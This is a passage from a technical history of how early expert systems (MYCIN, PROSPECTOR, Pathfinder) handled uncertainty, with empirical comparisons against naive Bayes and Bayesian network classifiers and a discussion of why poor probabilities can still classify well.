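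The size of the error also depends on whether the conditions tend to occur together. In one comparison, two conditions each had a prior of .5, and the evidence gave one a certainty factor of .8 and the other −.8. MYCIN assigned −.8 to both being true. The correct value was −.75 if the conditions tended to occur together and −.50 if they tended not to.

The modified version repaired one of MYCIN's known faults. It scored .997 on the problem where MYCIN did worst, which had conditionally independent evidence. But it scored .011 on a problem with three positively associated conditions, where the original did well, because MYCIN's two faults had partly cancelled each other. When the evidence about the conditions is mixed, the modified program uses only the most negative one and often changes its estimate in the wrong direction, whereas the original leaves its estimate unchanged.

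### PROSPECTOR on random tables

Yadrick, Perrin and colleagues (1986), the McDonnell Douglas group that devised the running table, tested PROSPECTOR in a similar way in *Evaluation of Uncertain Inference Models I*. They generated 800 random tables with two findings and one conclusion. In half of the tables the findings were independent in the whole population, and in the other half they could have any association. PROSPECTOR received exact probabilities as inputs, so all the errors came from its formulas.

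The error exceeded .50 on many tables. Most of these had an odd pattern, such as two findings that each support c alone but count against it together. Yadrick and colleagues decided that such problems lay outside PROSPECTOR's scope and kept only the 139 tables in which the probability of c with only one finding lay between its probabilities with neither and with both. The running table would have qualified. They gave each finding new probabilities of 0, .2, .5, .8 and 1, which made 25 combinations per table and 3,475 test cases in all.

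| Findings | Tables | Average error | Largest error in a table, on average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 66 | .014 | .055 |
| Associated | 73 | .022 | .083 |

These averages cover only the one-sixth of the tables that suited the method, and they give equal weight to all 25 combinations. In one of the group's examples, two independent findings are each true half the time, and c has probability .10 with neither, .50 with one and .90 with both. Learning that one finding is present, with the other still unknown, raises the probability of c to .70, or odds of 2.33. PROSPECTOR therefore gives odds of 2.33 × 2.33 = 5.44 for both, a probability of .845 instead of .90. The average error for this table is about .01, but the largest error, .055, occurs when the user is certain that both findings are present or that both are absent. Users are probably certain more often than not, so in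 practice the error would often be nearer the maximum.

The error grew with the strength of the evidence. PROSPECTOR was most accurate when the findings hardly affected the conclusion, which is when an expert system is least useful. A second example, which resembles parts of PROSPECTOR's real mineral networks, has two independent findings with priors of .01 and .02 and a conclusion, c, with a prior of .05. The first finding raises the probability of c to .60, the second raises it to .70, and both together raise it to .95. If a geologist considers each finding 50% likely, PROSPECTOR's formulas give c a probability of .84, while the exact answer is .57.

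### Tuning the numbers

Builders of real systems rarely used the theoretically correct numbers. They adjusted them until the program gave sensible answers. Wise, Perrin and colleagues (1987), in *The Role of Tuning Uncertain Inference Systems*, therefore gave each method the best numbers possible. For 109 random tables, a search program chose the parameters that brought each method's 25 answers as close as possible to the exact ones. They added a plain linear equation for comparison, expecting it to do worst:

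P(c) = a + b₁ × P(e1) + b₂ × P(e2).

| Method | Parameters | Typical error | Worst table |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear equation | 3 | .048 | .152 |
| MYCIN | 5 | .048 | .156 |
| PROSPECTOR | 7 | .047 | .148 |
| Independence model | 4 | .006 | .036 |

MYCIN and PROSPECTOR did no better than the linear equation, and they failed on the same tables. All three are accurate when the effects of the findings add up, which means that

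P(c | both) = P(c | e1 only) + P(c | e2 only) − P(c | neither).

In the running table, the right-hand side is .714 + .50 − .80 = .414, which is .164 above the true value of .25. The relation that Wise and colleagues fitted to their results implies that all three methods would have a typical error of about .02 on this table, even after perfect tuning.

The "independence model" in this test, which differs from naive Bayes, stores the probability of c for all four patterns of findings and assumes only that e1 and e2 are independent of each other when they are uncertain. It is exact whenever the findings are known. With 19 findings, the same model would need 524,288 numbers unless someone could show that most of them were unnecessary, so its good result doesn't solve the original problem of needing too many numbers.

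Tuning can also be automatic. Caruana (1987), in *The Automatic Training of Rule Bases that Use Numerical Uncertainty Representations*, had a program adjust the certainty factors of about 50 rules in a small classifier. All three trained versions, including the one that started with every factor at zero, beat the best version an expert had tuned by hand. But the trained factors differed between versions, so it is hard to say what any one factor means.

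### Programs built by people

In *Comparing Expert Systems Built Using Different Uncertain Inference Systems*, Vaughan, Perrin and colleagues (1989) tested whether an inexact method could make up for its errors by being easier for experts to use. Sixty volunteers from their company first learned, by trial and error, to tell from a temperature and a pressure reading whether an imaginary machine was faulty. The probability of a fault was .9 if both readings were high, .2 if only one was and .1 if neither was. Once the volunteers were right about 85% of the time, each built a small expert system with one of six methods, tried it out and revised it until satisfied. The finished systems diagnosed thirty new cases.

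| Method | Correct, readings agree | Correct, one reading high |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EMYCIN (MYCIN without its medical rules) | 90% | 31% |
| PROSPECTOR | 85% | 26% |
| Independence model | 87% | 74% |
| Linear equation | 85% | 53% |
| Fuzzy sets | 84% | 57% |
| Dempster–Shafer theory | 93% | 60% |

(Fuzzy sets let a reading be "high" to a degree, and Dempster–Shafer theory lets a program leave some of its belief uncommitted.)

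When the readings conflicted, a system that always answered "working" would have been right about 80% of the time, but the EMYCIN and PROSPECTOR systems usually predicted a fault. Their builders had judged such cases better themselves, since during the learning trials they were no more likely than the other volunteers to guess "fault". They made their rules too strong, possibly because these methods require the builder to rate one finding at a time. The machine is faulty in 69% of all cases with a high temperature, but in only 20% of those where the pressure is normal. A builder rating the rule "high temperature suggests a fault" may well be thinking of the 69%.

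The test used a toy problem in which the two findings interact strongly, with ten people per method. Even so, the result counts against the claim that certainty factors suited the way people think.

### Pathfinder

The first large comparison on a real task used Pathfinder, the program for diagnosing lymph-node diseases. *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* (Heckerman, 1988) compared naive Bayes with two other methods, using the same expert's probabilities for all three. One, the odds-likelihood method, gives each disease its own likelihood ratios. With more than two diseases, the resulting probabilities usually don't add up to 1, so the program rescaled them. The other was the Pathfinder group's original method, which the group had devised itself, inspired by Dempster–Shafer theory.

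A pathology resident recorded the features of 26 difficult cases. The expert rated each method's probabilities from 0 to 10 and also gave his own probabilities. To measure the quality of decisions, Heckerman asked the expert how bad each possible misdiagnosis would be and expressed the answers in micromorts, or one-in-a-million chances of death. A method's loss was zero if its diagnosis was the best one according to the expert's own probabilities.

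| Method | Expert's rating | Best diagnosis, out of 24 | Average loss (micromorts) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naive Bayes | 8.52 | 17 | 831 |
| Odds-likelihood | 7.33 | 17 | 831 |
| Dempster–Shafer-inspired | 0.03 | 12 | 10,587 |

Heckerman left out two cases in which both naive Bayes and the odds-likelihood method gave every disease a probability of zero. The averages weight common diseases more heavily than rare ones.

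Naive Bayes and the odds-likelihood method led to equally good decisions but gave different probabilities. Suppose three diseases are initially equally likely, and a patient has ten findings, each of which occurs in 80% of patients with the first disease, 60% with the second and 20% with the third. Naive Bayes gives the first disease a probability of .95, while the odds-likelihood method gives it .57 and the second disease .43. Both methods rank the first disease as most likely, so a program that reports only the most likely diagnosis would give the same answer with either one.

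In five of the 24 cases, the expert preferred the odds-likelihood probabilities to those from naive Bayes. Heckerman thought that some findings in these cases overlapped, so naive Bayes counted them twice and gave probabilities that were too extreme. The odds-likelihood method also counted them twice, but it tended to flatten the probabilities, which offset part of the error.

The third method failed for different reasons. Its score for a disease was 1 minus the product of (1 − P(disease | finding)) over all the findings. If a disease has a prior of .10, ten findings unrelated to it produce a score of 1 − .9¹⁰ = .65, because the formula counts the prior ten times. A finding that rules the disease out contributes a factor of 1 and leaves the score unchanged. An extra loss of nearly 10,000 micromorts is about a 1% chance of death per patient.

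In *Probabilistic Similarity Networks*, Heckerman (1991) then compared the naive Bayes version of Pathfinder with a later one that represented dependences among the features. On 53 new cases, the expert's average rating rose from 7.99 to 8.94. The number of best diagnoses rose only from 47 to 50, but the average loss fell from 340 micromorts to 16. The average loss per wrong choice was about 3,000 micromorts for the older version's six and about 280 for the newer version's three. At the expert's valuation of $20 per micromort, the improvement was worth about $6,000 a case. The new version had taken only about 40 more hours to build.

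The dependences themselves explain only part of this difference. In 12 cases the expert rated the newer version higher by more than 1.5 points. In three of them, the community pathologist, who took the resident's role in this test, had entered features that depended on one another. In five, the gain came from better estimates, because the expert found it easier to judge a feature once another was given. The newer version also had other improvements, and the expert who judged both versions had supplied their probabilities. The losses varied so much from case to case that a difference this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

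### Naive Bayes against richer networks

In Pathfinder, an expert supplied the dependences. Friedman, Geiger and Goldszmidt tested whether a program could improve on naive Bayes by learning the dependences from records (*Bayesian Network Classifiers*, 1997). They used 25 data sets, 23 of them from a public collection at the University of California, Irvine. These covered subjects such as diabetes, credit applications, soybean diseases and letter recognition, and ranged from 80 to 20,000 records.

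In the first experiment, a program learned an unrestricted Bayesian network using a score equivalent to BIC. The network was significantly more accurate than naive Bayes on six data sets and significantly less accurate on six others, each with more than 15 attributes. It did worse on these because the score favors networks that describe the whole joint distribution well, and with many attributes, most of that description concerns how they relate to one another rather than to the diagnosis. On the soybean data, the learned network used only five of the 35 attributes to predict the disease.

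Friedman and colleagues then developed tree-augmented naive Bayes, which keeps naive Bayes's arrows from the conclusion to every finding and allows each finding one more parent. To choose the extra arrows, they adapted Chow and Liu's method, measuring the association between two findings within each value of the conclusion. In the running table, this adds the arrow from e1 to e2 and gives the exact probability, .25.

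Tree-augmented networks were more accurate than naive Bayes overall, and smoothing improved them further. The extra arrows divide the records into smaller groups, and small groups give unreliable frequencies. The remedy was to add five imaginary cases to each group, divided according to how common each value was in the data as a whole. Smoothing made a large difference on a set of 148 lymphography patients with 18 attributes and four possible diagnoses:

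| Error rate, lymphography | Without smoothing | With smoothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Naive Bayes | 20.3% | 18.3% |
| Tree-augmented | 33.1% | 15.0% |

So on the same patients, modelling the dependences made the program much worse or somewhat better, depending on how it estimated the numbers.

Both classifiers are still in use. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) uses them to predict how operators respond to alarms. *Discriminative classification with generative features* (2025) tests naive Bayes, logistic regression and a hybrid of the two on seven data sets from the Irvine collection. The hybrid had the lowest error on several, including sets of census, radar and sonar data, but mostly when there were many training records. Logistic regression also tends to overtake naive Bayes as the number of records grows.

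### Why poor probabilities can still classify well

If a program only has to choose between c and "not c", its choice depends only on whether the probability of c is above one half. In the earlier example of two partly overlapping findings, the correct probability of disease was .60 and naive Bayes gave .80. The error is large, but both values are above one half, so the choice is the same. Double counting often moves the probability further from one half in this way, because it exaggerates whatever the evidence already favours.

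Counting a finding twice can lead a program to the wrong choice. In another earlier example, the double-counted finding outweighed an unrelated one that should have decided the matter.

A second reason for naive Bayes's good record is that it estimates few numbers, each from many patients, so its answers vary little from one set of records to another. Friedman and colleagues cite the statistician Jerome Friedman, who showed that this steadiness can make up for a large systematic error. Suppose again that the correct probability is .60. A program that answers .80 every time always makes the better choice. A program that uses the full joint table might find only five recorded patients with the same findings. Its estimate is right on average, but there is a 32% chance that two or fewer of the five had the disease, in which case the program makes the wrong choice.

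### Unequal costs and later stages

The threshold is one half only if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Suppose that failing to treat a patient with c does 7 units of harm and treating a patient without it does 3. Treatment is then worthwhile if the probability of c is above .30. For a patient with both findings in the running table, the exact probability is .25, so treatment is not worthwhile, but naive Bayes (.324) and MYCIN (.341) give values above the threshold. Treating does an average of .75 × 3 = 2.25 units of harm, and not treating does .25 × 7 = 1.75, so the same error that was harmless at a threshold of one half now adds an average of half a unit of harm for each such patient.

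In medicine, some misdiagnoses commonly do much more harm than others. In Heckerman's example, a patient whose viral infection is mistaken for cat-scratch disease takes unnecessary antibiotics for a few weeks. A patient whose Hodgkin's disease is mistaken for a viral infection may see the chance of a cure fall from 90% to less than 20%. Yet in the 1988 test, weighing these harms instead of choosing the most probable disease reduced the average loss by only 20 micromorts. In 20 of the 24 cases, at least 95% of the probability was on diseases with the same treatment and outlook, so choosing among them made little difference. The resident had entered every notable feature at the outset. With fewer findings, the probabilities would have been less decisive and their accuracy would have mattered more.

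MYCIN tolerated coarse certainty factors, but Caruana doubted that programs that must pick one conclusion would do the same, since MYCIN only had to cover a group of likely organisms.

A wrong probability can also cause errors later, when the program combines it with other information. For the patient with the overlapping findings, the correct probability of .60 and the program's .80 both lead to a diagnosis of the disease. If a further, unrelated test then has a likelihood ratio of 1/3, the correct probability falls to .33 but the program's falls only to .57, so the program keeps a diagnosis it should drop.

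Overconfidence can even keep a program from ordering the test. Gorry's program ordered a test if the expected reduction in error was worth more than the test cost. Suppose a biopsy would settle the diagnosis and costs 30% as much as a wrong diagnosis. With the correct probability of .60, the chance of error without the biopsy is .40, so the biopsy is worth doing. A program that overestimates the probability as .80 would calculate a .20 chance of error and not order the biopsy.
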